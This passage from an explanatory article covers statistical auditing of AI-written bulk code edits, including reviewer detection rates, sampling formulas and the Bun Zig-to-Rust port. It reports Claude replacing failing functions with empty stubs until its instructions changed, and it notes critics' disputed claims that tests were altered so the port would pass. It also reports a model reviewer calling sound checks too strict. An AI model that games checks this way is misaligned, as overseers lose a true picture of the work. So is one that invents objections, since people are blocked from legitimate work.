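The percentages cover only wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input, since any check would catch the rest. The counts in the second row can't be used as defect rates for a normal campaign, because the researchers picked tasks that the upgrade had broken.

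GPT-5.6-luna wrote about half as many wrong programs as gpt-oss-20b, but its mistakes were harder to catch. Even with the edge-case input, 12 of its wrong programs passed, compared with six of gpt-oss-20b's. This result is imprecise because it rests on 23 programs from nine documented changes. But it suggests that when a team moves to a better model, the defect rate may fall while the team's tests miss a larger share of the remaining defects.

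### What missed defects do to the sample size

Let s be the detection rate, the probability that an inspector who examines a defective edit recognises the defect. The inspector may be a person, a model or a test. If a fraction p of the edits is defective, each random draw produces a recognised defect with probability p × s. The chance of recognising at least one in n draws from a large lot is therefore:

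P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

The rule of thumb changes from 3/p to 3/(ps), so an inspector who finds half the defects must examine about twice as many edits. The table applies the study's detection rates to a hypothetical lot that is 1% defective. The table is only an illustration, because a team would run automatic tests on every edit, and a human reader may catch more or fewer defects than these tests did.

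| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Edits to examine | Chance that 299 edits reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect inspector | 299 | 5% |
| 0.886 | gpt-oss-20b, edge-case input added | 337 | 7% |
| 0.519 | GPT-5.6-luna, edge-case input added | 576 | 21% |
| 0.483 | gpt-oss-20b, typical input only | 619 | 24% |
| 0.287 | GPT-5.6-luna, typical input only | 1,043 | 42% |

With a detection rate of 0.483, a team that reads 299 edits has a 24% risk of accepting a lot that is 1% defective, even though it believes the risk is 5%. In the small lot with 20 wrong edits among 1,000, the chance of finding none of them in fifty readings rises from 0.355 to about 0.61.

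A larger sample can make up for misses only if the inspector has some chance of recognising every kind of defect. Suppose she always spots a wrong type but never notices a missing `@Test` marker. Her average detection rate might be 0.5, but a lot whose only defects are missing markers will pass no matter how much of it she reads.

Even reading the whole lot leaves defects in place. If 650 of 65,000 edits are wrong, a full reading misses about 336 of them at a detection rate of 0.483 and about 74 at 0.886. At a given detection rate, the more defects the lot starts with, the more remain after the reading.

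Missed defects also change Deming's cost comparison, because reading an edit saves the repair cost only when the reader catches the defect. The break-even defect rate becomes k₁/(s × k₂). With k₁ = $2 per reading, k₂ = $400 per repair and a detection rate s of 0.483, it rises from 0.5% to 1.04%. A lot that is 1% defective is then slightly cheaper to merge unread, although it should be read in full if readers catch every defect.

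### False alarms

Inspectors also reject correct edits. In the free-form experiment, each model wrote some of its own tests and stated the expected outputs. The tests from gpt-oss-20b rejected 61 of its 94 correct programs because the stated outputs were wrong, and those from GPT-5.6-luna rejected 23 of its 176. Tests using the researchers' own inputs rejected none of these correct programs. The expected outputs for those inputs came from running the old program on the old version, so no one had to predict them.

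Model reviewers can be too strict in the same way. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna audit their hidden checks, it objected that many demanded more than the stated requirement. Three people, including the first author, later reviewed 40 of the checks without seeing the model's verdicts. GPT-5.6-luna had called 11 of the 40 too strict, and none of the three people agreed with it on any of the 11. Claude Opus 5.5 raised no such objections to the 40 checks, while GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's stronger version of the same model, raised 13.

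Even a low false-alarm rate makes a plan with c = 0 unworkable. If a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of sound edits, a defect-free lot has only a 0.2% chance of passing 299 readings. Somebody therefore has to check each alarm, perhaps by writing a test that the edit fails. Misses are harder to deal with because nobody knows which approved edits to recheck.

When there are too many alarms to confirm, a team can still estimate the defect rate with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Let f be the false-alarm rate and q the share of edits that the inspector flags. The flags come from defective edits that the inspector recognises and sound edits that it flags by mistake:

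q = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The correction works badly when defects are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a task unrelated to code, where GPT-5.4 judged whether points from two peer reviewers were similar. In a calibration test, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones, so s was 0.871 and f was 0.032. If 1% of a lot were defective, an inspector with those rates would flag 4.0% of the lot, and nearly four fifths of the flags would be false.

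The formula correctly turns 4.0% back into 1% only if f is 0.032, but three mistakes in 94 are compatible with any rate from about 0.7% to 9%. At the low end of that range, the corrected defect rate would be 3.9%. At the high end it would be negative, and the paper's rule is then to report zero. To estimate a defect rate near 1% this way, a team would need to measure f on thousands of edits it knows are sound.

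The correction also becomes unstable when s is not much larger than f, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model checking the work of transaction-handling agents recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. In one batch, the model flagged nothing, so the formula gave a defect rate of zero or less, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

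### How many defects reviewers find

Most model reviewers in recent tests missed most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. The best two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found about 33% of these bugs when prompted to criticise and revise their own reviews. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google, found 8.1%, though 78% of its comments were useful. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also reports that several models found a low share of defects in reviews that ran over several rounds.

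A detection rate of 0.33 would require 907 readings to rule out a 1% defect rate, and a rate of 0.081 would require 3,697. Stronger models now exist and may find more. GPT-5.2 also caught more of the high-severity bugs (46%) than of the medium ones (27%). But Pereira and colleagues had used a model to remove bugs it classified as undetectable from the change alone, so the 33% probably overstates the share of all bugs these reviewers would catch. None of the pull requests came from a bulk edit, where a reviewer knows what kind of change to expect and might do better.

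Some reviewers miss defects partly by design. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in its code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. This makes sense for everyday work, but an audit with people available to check alarms should accept more false alarms to catch more defects. The same reviewer can be told to report as many findings as possible. It also found fewer of the known issues in model-written code than in human-written code, which is a reason not to apply a detection rate measured on human code to a model's bulk edit.

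Measured detection rates for human code reviewers are hard to find. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) is a well-known study of the Chromium OS project. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) gives that study's counts as 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 374 that missed one. The share that caught a defect, 58%, is not a detection rate, because a missed defect can enter the data only after somebody has found it. The study compares caught defects with missed ones to see what distinguishes them.

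The comparison is still useful for planning. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when the review lasted longer and less likely when the change touched more directories. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) cites an experiment by Braz and colleagues in which telling reviewers to look for security problems made them much more likely to find them, but adding a checklist did not improve detection further. An audit plan should therefore name the kinds of defect that matter, and a team should measure its own reviewers' detection rate under the same instructions.

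### Planting defects to measure s

The simplest way to measure s is to plant defects. Someone outside the audit breaks some sound edits, keeps a private list of them, and mixes them into the edits the readers receive. The share of planted defects that the readers find is an estimate of s. The planted defects must not count towards the lot's defect total, and the team has to remove them all before it merges anything.

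If readers find 20 of 30 planted defects, the estimated detection rate is 0.67, and the team needs 448 readings to rule out a 1% defect rate. But 20 out of 30 is compatible with a detection rate as low as 0.47, which would require 634 readings, so using the lower detection rate is safer.

The bigger difficulty is that planted defects may be easier to see than real ones. People who plant defects tend to choose textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), each of five Python functions contained one planted bug, and detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on how easily the bug could be recognized from the code alone. One function calculated a rate with the wrong interpolation method. The code was clean and the logic sound, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the code which convention it was supposed to follow. In all five reviews,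 the model raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

*Accepted but Wrong* allows a rough comparison between invented mistakes and real ones. The researchers wrote the wrong fragments in the menus, while the models made their own mistakes in the free-form programs. This time the models' figures include programs that crashed.

| Wrong programs caught | Typical input only | Edge-case input added |
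|---|---|---|
| Assembled from the researchers' fragments | 59% | 94% |
| Written by gpt-oss-20b | 54% | 90% |
| Written by qwen3.6 | 47% | 90% |
| Written by GPT-5.6-luna | 46% | 65% |

The checks caught a larger share of the invented mistakes in every case, and by a wide margin for GPT-5.6-luna. The two groups of mistakes also differ in other ways, so this result doesn't show how much any team's planted defects would mislead it.

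Planted defects can also be made harder to catch than real ones. The researchers later added 233 fragments chosen to give the old output on typical inputs, and the typical-input check caught only 1% of the wrong programs built from them. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, compared evaluations of automatic repairs and found that reported detection rates also changed with the mix of candidate repairs.

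A team can reduce the problem by planting copies of defects from earlier campaigns, especially those that a reviewer missed and that were found only after the merge. The planted set will still lack defects that nobody has ever found.

### Two readers and a blind audit

Two people who read the same edits independently can estimate s without any planted defects. If the second reader rejects B edits as defective and the first reader rejects m of those same edits, the first reader's detection rate is about m/B. If the first reader found a defects that the second missed, and the second found b that the first missed, then both missed about a × b/m. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many turn up in both.

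*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* reports a human audit of 150 of 823 generated checkers. The sample was stratified by project and included every checker from projects with ten or fewer and at least five from each of the others, with more from larger projects. Two raters worked without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's. Each compared a checker's code with the sentence in the project's documentation that it was meant to enforce, then accepted or rejected the checker. A rater who could not decide had to reject it.

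One rater rejected 15 checkers and the other rejected 22, including 14 that both rejected. If every rejection was justified, the first rater caught 14 of the second's 22 defects, or 64%, and the second caught 14 of the first's 15, or 93%. The first rater alone rejected one checker and the second alone rejected eight, so the number that both missed would be 1 × 8/14, or less than one. But if the second rater's eight were all false alarms, the first rater missed nothing. A third person would have to settle the disputed cases before anyone could use these rates to plan an audit.

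The raters accepted 87.2% of the checkers on average (95% confidence interval 82.1% to 92.3%), with each project weighted by its share of the 823. That implies about 105 faulty checkers in the whole collection, with a plausible range of 63 to 147. Every sampled checker had already passed its own small set of test cases, so the audit measured the faults those tests had missed. Those faults were common enough to measure with 150 readings.

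The two-reader method assumes that one reader's chance of missing a defect doesn't depend on whether the other missed it. But some defects are hard for anyone to spot, and a reviewing model may share the misunderstandings of the model that wrote the edit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues provide a case where the right answer is known. Of 297 especially deceptive wrong programs, 31 passed the edge-case input, 24 passed a set of inputs written by GPT-5.6-luna, and 10 passed both.

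The two sets of inputs can be treated as two readers. Both caught 252 of the defective programs, one alone caught 14, and the other alone caught 21. The formula estimates that both missed 14 × 21/252, or about one program, but they actually missed ten. Its estimates of their individual detection rates are nearly right (0.92 instead of 0.90 for the edge-case input), so the method is fairly safe for judging one reader but much less safe for counting the defects that neither found.

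### Having a model judge every edit first

A model can read an entire lot at a cost people couldn't match. Its verdicts are too unreliable to accept alone, but they can make a sample read by people more informative. In two-phase sampling, the model first sorts all the edits into a flagged pile and an accepted pile. People then read a random sample from each pile without knowing which pile an edit came from.

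Suppose, hypothetically, that a model flags 600 of 10,000 edits. People read 200 of the flagged edits and find 24 defects, or 12%. They also read 400 of the accepted edits and find six, or 1.5%. The estimate weights each rate by the size of its pile, as with Bloomberg's strata:

0.06 × 12% + 0.94 × 1.5% = 2.13%

That makes about 213 wrong edits, 72 flagged and 141 accepted. The model therefore caught about 34% of them (72/213), close to the best results in *CR-Bench-v2*. A team that read only the flagged edits would have learned how many alarms were false but nothing about the 141 misses.

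With such a weak reviewer, two-phase sampling gains little. The standard error is 0.57 percentage points, the same as for 600 edits drawn at random from the whole lot. Reading more of the accepted edits and fewer of the flagged ones would lower it only to about 0.53. If the reviewer had flagged the same number of edits but caught 90% of the defects, the same 600 readings would give a standard error of 0.27. A simple random sample would need about 2,200 readings to match that.

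Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to make the correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a version in which people read a random sample of the whole lot, regardless of the model's verdicts. The estimate is the share of the lot that the model flagged, minus the difference between the share of the sample it flagged and the share people found defective. If the model flagged 6% of the lot, and in the sample it flagged 7% where people found 2.5%, the estimate is 6% − (7% − 2.5%), or 1.5%.

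Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it can still be less precise than ignoring the model. For the hypothetical lot, its standard error with 600 readings would be about 1.0 point, compared with 0.57 from the human readings alone. The error is larger because every false alarm adds noise, and false alarms greatly outnumber real defects.

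A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the model's verdicts a weight, λ:

p̂ = human defect rate in the sample + λ × (model's flag rate in the unread edits − its flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. The best λ for the hypothetical lot is only about 0.1, so this reviewer's flags contribute little. For simple right-or-wrong verdicts, the tuned method is equivalent in large samples to estimating the defect rate in each pile and averaging the rates, weighted by pile size. If people deliberately read more of the flagged edits, the team should use the pile weights, because the formula for prediction-powered inference assumes that the model's verdict did not affect which edits people read.

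Both methods rely on the human verdicts being correct. If people recognise only two thirds of the defects in the edits they read from each pile, the hypothetical lot contains about 320 wrong edits instead of 213, and comparing the model's verdicts with those of the same people will not reveal the difference.

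## The Bun port to Rust: rare defects in a million-line change

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used language models to translate Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days and added 1,009,272 lines. Two model reviewers checked the code, and Sumner merged it once it passed Bun's full test suite. In July, Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the port had introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that worked before.

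The port introduced about one regression per 53,000 added lines. When defects are this rare, a random sample will probably miss them, so a clean result is weak evidence that none remain.

Sumner has an interest in the port's success because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the Claude models he used. But he describes several of the mistakes in detail and gives issue numbers, so outsiders can check them.

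### How Sumner made and checked the port

Bun's Zig code had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files, not counting comments. Programmers manage memory themselves in Zig, and memory mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones and tried it on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth applied the corrections.

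The first full translation did not work. Reorganising it exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, and Claude began replacing the faulty functions with empty stubs until Sumner changed its instructions. The models then worked through the test suite, whose tests are written in TypeScript and so could run against either version of Bun. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. By the time of the merge, every test passed on all six platforms. The Linux run included 60,624 tests and almost 1.4 million checks.

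Sumner also compared much of the Zig and Rust code side by side and checked that the model reviewers were catching discrepancies. He doesn't say how much he read or how he chose it, so readers can't use his comparison to estimate the defect rate in the code he didn't read.

### Two of the 19 regressions

One regression came from an assertion, a line that checks a condition the programmer believes is always true. The Zig code added a file to a list and checked that it was in the expected position, all inside one assertion. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs the code inside the brackets. Claude translated it as `debug_assert!`, which Rust's compiler removes from release builds, including the code that added the file.

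Released versions of Bun therefore never added the file, which broke automatic page updates during development for some projects that use React, a library for building web pages. The fault didn't appear in debug builds. A reviewer comparing the original code with the Rust port would see nearly identical lines and would have to know how the two languages treat assertions to spot the fault.

Another regression came from a placeholder that was never replaced. Bun stores long filenames in a list that grows in blocks, and in the Zig code each block held 2,048 entries. Claude wrote 64 instead, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceed.

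A test would need more than 270,000 filenames to reach that limit, but a person who read the comment might spot the problem at once. Reading a random sample of the edits can therefore find defects that tests miss, if the sample includes them.

Sumner says most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The team had fixed all 19 regressions by July. He also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes, so the port may have made Bun more reliable overall.

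### Regressions and criticism since July

The first stable release of the Rust version came out on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). Two weeks later, the release notes *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) listed fixes for at least nine regressions in version 1.4.0. One regression made network requests fail early if the program set a time limit of four seconds or less. Another stopped a function from deleting a directory together with its contents.

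The notes do not say that the port caused these regressions. Version 1.4.0 also contained rewritten HTTP modules and fixes for more than 2,900 issues. One of the nine regressions affected arrays that contain themselves, and it probably came from Bun's JavaScript engine, a separate C++ library that Sumner did not port. The number of porting mistakes is probably above 19, since far more people could try the stable version, but nobody appears to have published a new count. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports fixes for another 166 issues in October, but its summary gives no separate figure for the port.

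Some users ran the port before its stable release. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supports Sumner's statement that the tool already used the port. Sumner says barely anyone noticed the switch. Prisma, a database company, reports that the port handled the memory leaks and lost database connections that Prisma had met in the older version. These reports are good evidence about the parts of Bun that those programs use, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

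Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for the Rust code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he is not a neutral critic either. His objection is partly right. A test can detect a change in behaviour even if the original program was full of bugs, because it only has to compare the new result with the old one. But tests can't detect changes in behaviour they don't cover, and Bun's long list of old bugs suggests that its tests left a lot uncovered.

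*Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news article from Techzine, reports critics' claims that someone altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the team skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't rule out edits. An independent auditor could settle this by running the unmodified pre-port tests against the Rust version.

Others doubt that the port was finished when Sumner merged it. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 2,475 open pull requests from Bun's automated contributor in late July and noted that 11 weeks had passed without a release. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen later put the total number of open pull requests above 5,000. These pull request counts don't measure how many mistakes the port introduced, because a pull request may add a feature or fix an old bug.

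### What a random audit would have found

Suppose that Sumner had asked people to read a random 100 of the 1,448 translated files before merging. The calculation needs some assumptions. Each of the 19 known regressions lies in a different file, there are no others, and the readers recognise every regression they see. The chance that the sample contains at least one is then:

1 − C(1429, 100) / C(1448, 100) ≈ 0.75

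On average, the readers would find 1.3 regressions (100 × 19/1,448). If they recognised only half of those they saw, the chance of finding any would fall to about 49%. Even that may be optimistic, because two model reviewers and the test suite had already missed these regressions.

The team could instead divide the million added lines into 10,093 pieces of 100 lines and read 100 pieces. If the 19 regressions lie in 19 different pieces, the result looks very different:

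| | Files | 100-line pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the port | 1,448 | 10,093 |
| Defective units | 1.3% | 0.19% |
| Chance that 100 readings include a regression | 75% | 17% |
| Regressions found on average | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| Lines read, on average | 69,700 | 10,000 |

With c = 0, an audit by file would probably reject the port, while an audit by piece would probably accept it, even though the code and its 19 regressions are the same. The results differ mainly because an average file has almost 700 lines, so reading 100 files takes seven times as much work as reading 100 pieces. If the team spent the same effort on 697 pieces, its chance of finding a regression would be 74%, almost the same as with 100 files.

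To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 19 defects, people would have to read 210 files or 1,471 pieces, either of which is about 15% of the code.

The audit could still have provided a useful upper limit on the number of defective files in the port. If readers had found one defective file among the 100, the upper limit would have been 65 at 95% confidence. If they had found none, it would have been 41. Sumner could have used an audit of this size to detect hundreds of defective files, but not to reliably distinguish 19 from 50.

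If all nine later regressions also came from the port, and each was in yet another file, the readers' chance of finding at least one regression in a sample of 100 files would rise to 87%. They would still find only about two on average.

### Choosing the inspection unit

Smaller units spread the same amount of reading over more of the codebase. This helps when several defects are in the same file, as regressions with a shared cause might be. If the 19 regressions were in only ten files, a sample of 100 files would have a 51% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 697 pieces would still have a 74% chance, as long as each regression was in a separate piece.

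A small unit can also leave out the information needed to judge it. A reader who saw only the number 64 would not know it was wrong without checking the comment or the Zig code. Auditors can sample 100-line pieces but let the reader open any other file to judge them. They should count a defect only if it lies in the sampled piece, because otherwise the chance of finding it depends on how far the reader looked.

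In an audit of a port, sampling the old code is safer than sampling the new code. If Claude had left out a function altogether, no Rust line would exist to sample. An auditor who drew a random part of a Zig file and looked for its translation could discover the omission, because every part of the old program should have a counterpart in the new one.

Files also vary in size. If the auditor draws files at random, a 50-line file is as likely to be chosen as a 5,000-line file, even though the longer file probably contains more mistakes. With 100-line pieces, every line has about the same chance of selection.

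For a large port, a limit on the total number of regressions may be easier to understand than a defect rate, because the rate changes with the size of the unit.

### Why good tests make a clean sample less informative

Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a port of this kind needs an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well. Good tests reduce the number of defects, but they make the remaining ones harder to find by sampling.

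Suppose a port contains 10,000 pieces and 500 are defective. A random sample of 100 would include at least one defective piece more than 99% of the time. Now suppose that tests expose 95% of the defective pieces and the team corrects them. Only 25 remain, and a sample of the same size would include one just 22% of the time. The sample would therefore usually be clean even though the port still contains defects.

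By the rule of three, any clean sample of 100 gives an upper limit of about 3% on the defect rate, or roughly 300 of the 10,000 pieces. If the tests are good, the team may already have reason to believe the true number is far lower, so the sample adds little. Finding a defect would be more informative, because it might mean the tests were worse than the team had thought.

A sample is even less useful for finding one particular mistake, because the chance of including it equals the share of the code that people read. To have a 95% chance of reading the file with the faulty assertion, they would have to read 1,376 of the 1,448 files. Dividing the code into smaller pieces would not reduce that share.

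When the team knows what to look for, a targeted search is far more efficient than reading a random sample. A script can list every `debug_assert!` in Bun, and people can check whether any of them contains an expression that does work the program needs. Before the next port, the team could list constructs that look alike in Zig and Rust but behave differently, then read every place where they occur. Random reading is more useful for finding kinds of mistake that nobody has listed.

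### When one defect in 10,000 is too many

A defect rate of one in 10,000 pieces of code may be acceptable for display text. For example, one of Bun's 19 regressions printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`, which does little harm. The same rate could be unacceptable in code that controls access to private records, because a single mistake could expose all of them.

A team can apply Deming's cost comparison to each part of the code separately. It compares the cost of reading a part with the expected loss, which is the average damage from merging that part unread:

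Expected loss = number of pieces × defect rate × cost of one defect

The table divides a hypothetical port of 10,093 pieces into three parts. It assumes a defect rate of one in 10,000 in every part and a reading cost of $20 per piece. The costs per defect are also invented.

| Part of the code | Pieces | Cost of one defect | Expected loss if unread | Cost of reading all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display text | 1,000 | $100 | $10 | $20,000 |
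| Ordinary functions | 8,893 | $20,000 | $17,786 | $177,860 |
| Access control | 200 | $5,000,000 | $100,000 | $4,000 |

The team should read all the access-control code and leave the display text unread. Even if people recognise only half the defects, reading the access-control code costs $4,000 and prevents $50,000 of expected loss. It would break even at a detection rate of 4%.

Whether to read the ordinary functions is less certain. If one in 10,000 had a defect, reading them all would cost ten times as much as the damage it could prevent. But the known regressions in Bun amount to one in 531 pieces. At that rate, the expected loss from the ordinary functions would be about $335,000, and reading them all would save money if people caught more than 53% of the defects.

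Sampling can't easily show which of these rates is right. At a rate of one in 10,000, a port of this size would have a single defective piece, so ruling out that rate would again require reading 95% of the code.

The team could instead use Laplace's rule to estimate the defect rate from a small sample. If the team read 100 functions and found no defects, the estimate would be 1/102. That is above the break-even rate of one in 1,000, so the team would read all the ordinary functions. The estimate would fall to the break-even rate only after about 1,000 functions without a defect. With so few defects, the estimate depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption.

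A small chance of a huge loss can also have the same expected loss as a certain but much smaller one. A company that could not survive a $5 million mistake might therefore sensibly spend more to avoid it than the expected loss alone would justify.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of defect

When an audit finds defects, a team can search the rest of the code for more of the same kinds. The Good–Turing estimate can then help the team judge how many defects of other kinds might remain. The British statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

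The auditor reads n random pieces and counts f₁, the number of kinds of defect that appeared exactly once. The chance that the next reading reveals a kind nobody has seen is then about:

f₁ / n

The reason is that the readings were in random order, so each of the n readings was equally likely to come last. The last reading would have revealed a new kind of defect only if no other reading contained that kind, so the kind must appear exactly once in the sample. This is true of f₁ of the n readings, so the chance that the last one revealed a new kind is f₁/n.

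Suppose, hypothetically, that people read 500 pieces from a port of 10,000 and find 12 defects, each in a different piece:

| Kind of defect | Times found |
|---|---|
| Necessary work inside `debug_assert!` | 5 |
| Crash on data of odd length | 3 |
| Unfinished placeholder | 1 |
| Wrong text on the screen | 1 |
| Memory never released | 1 |
| Wrong time limit | 1 |

Four of the six known kinds of defect appear only once, so the next piece read has about a 4/500, or 0.8%, chance of containing a new kind. Its chance of containing any defect is 12/500, or 2.4%, so about a third of the remaining defects should be of kinds nobody has seen. If the team searched the whole port for the six known kinds and corrected every case, about 76 of the 9,500 unread pieces would still be wrong.

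That figure is rough because it is based on only four observations. A process that averages anywhere from about one to ten could easily produce a count of four, so the true number of wrong pieces could be roughly 20 to 195.

The estimate also depends on how the auditors define a kind of defect. If they counted the five `debug_assert!` defects as separate kinds because each affected a different feature, nine kinds would appear once and the estimate would rise to 1.8%. If they grouped the four single defects together as "other", the estimate would fall to zero. The most practical definition puts two defects in the same kind if one search would find both. The team should write that rule down before it reads any code.

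The Good–Turing estimate is also zero for a clean sample, since no kind of defect has appeared even once. New kinds may still remain, so the team should use the rule of three instead. The estimate also leaves out defects that the readers don't recognise. If nobody knows that `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds, the readers won't count the defects this causes, however often they occur in the sample.

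The formula estimates how often new kinds of defect will turn up, but not how many there are or how much harm they could do. A 0.8% chance might come from one fairly common kind that the sample missed by luck, or from fifty very rare ones. One of them could be a fault in access control, so the team should read all the access-control code regardless of the estimate.

The formula can't be applied to Bun's 19 known regressions. Sumner's team did not find them by reading a random sample, so there is no value for n, and he doesn't sort all of them by kind. To produce an estimate for the port, someone would have to draw random pieces of the old Zig code, compare them with their translations, and record every result, even when they found nothing wrong.

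## Four runs of one migration: correlated defects

Sumner's models translated Bun once, so nobody knows which regressions a second attempt would have avoided. In *What a Diff Makes*, Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin (2025) had a model attempt one migration four times. The later attempts mostly failed in the same places as the first.

If failures depend on the site, similar sites are likely to fail together, and the defects in a lot will form clusters. A random sample of individual edits works just as well when the defects are clustered, but a sample of whole files can provide much less information than its size suggests.

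### What four runs got right

Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote AIMigrate, a tool that updates a program when a library it depends on changes. It gives a language model each of the program's files together with a diff, a line-by-line record of what changed in the library. They used it to move TyphoidSim, which simulates the spread of typhoid, to a new version of Starsim, a framework for modelling diseases. The new version attaches units of time to values that used to be plain numbers and renames many methods. The completed migration changed TyphoidSim in 220 places.

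| Runs combined | Right in at least one run | Expected if every site had a 47% chance | Expected with 131 easier sites and 89 impossible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | 124 | 159 | 125 |
| 3 | 130 | 188 | 130 |
| 4 | 131 | 203 | 131 |

The first run got 104 of the 220 changes right, or 47%. At the same success rate, the second run would have got about 55 of the other 116 right, but it got 20. The third run added six more and the fourth added one, for a total of 131. Four independent runs would have produced about 203, because 220 × (1 − 0.527⁴) ≈ 203.

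The last column is calculated by assuming that a run has a 79% chance of success at each of 131 sites and no chance at the other 89. The 79% and the 131/89 split were chosen to match the results for one run and four runs, but they also give values within one of the results for two and three. Under this assumption, chance caused about 27 of the first run's 116 failures, and the sites themselves caused the other 89.

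A failure here is not always a defect, because Rosenfeld and colleagues counted a change as right only if it was identical to the reference migration. A sound edit with a different comment counted as wrong. The reference also depended on the model's output, since a maintainer had made it by merging the valid changes from the same four runs and finishing the job by hand. This probably raised the number of matches, because a valid edit from any run could become the reference. It also suggests that many of the 89 sites needed a person, although the maintainer may only have tidied some of them.

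The runs differed more in which places they changed than in the errors they made. Of the places that needed changing, the first run changed 144 and the second 140. Together they covered 176, while independent runs would have covered about 192. A second run therefore helped more with finding places to change than with editing them correctly.

The example script for this migration calls GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably get more than 47% right. Its remaining failures could still recur at the same sites. A team that reruns a model and reads only the sites where the results differ would miss any mistake the model repeats in every run.

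The experiment compares attempts at the same site and doesn't report how many failures each file contained, so it can't show directly that failures at neighbouring sites are correlated. But if the model fails to migrate one call to a renamed method with new arguments, it is likely to fail on other calls to that method too.

### When clustering matters

Clustering doesn't change the chance that a simple random sample of individual edits from a fixed lot will contain no wrong ones. Because the draw is random, that chance depends only on the size of the lot, the number of wrong edits and the number of edits read. If 650 of 65,000 edits are wrong, a random sample of 298 has a 5% chance of missing them all, whether the 650 are scattered or fill 65 files of ten edits each.

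The result changes if the team draws whole files. Suppose it reads 30 files of ten edits each, and the defects fill 1% of the files. The 300 readings give only 30 chances of finding a bad file, so the sample will contain no defects 74% of the time.

Clustering also matters when a team applies an audit result to its next batch. Suppose nine batches in ten have no defects, and the tenth contains a construct that the model always gets wrong, which makes 10% of that batch defective. The average defect rate is 1%. A sample of 299 edits drawn across many batches would be clean only 5% of the time, but a sample of 299 from a single batch would be clean about 90% of the time. A clean result is good evidence about that batch, but the next one still has a one in ten chance of being 10% defective. To learn about the process, the team has to audit more batches. By the rule of three, even 30 clean batches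 would not rule out one in ten being bad.

A shared cause can also make many sites fail at the same time. In the account-identifier example, every remaining `(int)` cast starts to corrupt data once new identifiers exceed 2,147,483,647. A hundred services that fail on the same day may do far more damage than a hundred separate faults. Deming's comparison uses an average repair cost per defect, so the team should account for simultaneous failures in that average.

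### The design effect

Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013) recount in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* that public health programmes took up lot sampling in the 1980s to find districts with poor services or too much disease. Visiting households scattered at random is expensive, so surveyors often choose a few villages and visit several households in each. Households in the same village tend to be alike, and edits in the same file may be too.

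The design effect measures how much information is lost because errors in the same file are correlated. Suppose a team draws k files and reads m edits in each, for a total of n = km edits. Let p be the probability that an edit is wrong, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between errors in two edits from the same file. This correlation is 0 if knowing whether one edit is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is, and 1 if all the edits in a file are right or wrong together.

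Each edit adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of defects found. Within a file, each edit also has m − 1 neighbours, and each of those pairings adds ρp(1 − p). The total is:

Variance = n × p(1 − p) + n × (m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent edits the variance would be n × p(1 − p), so clustering multiplies it by the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

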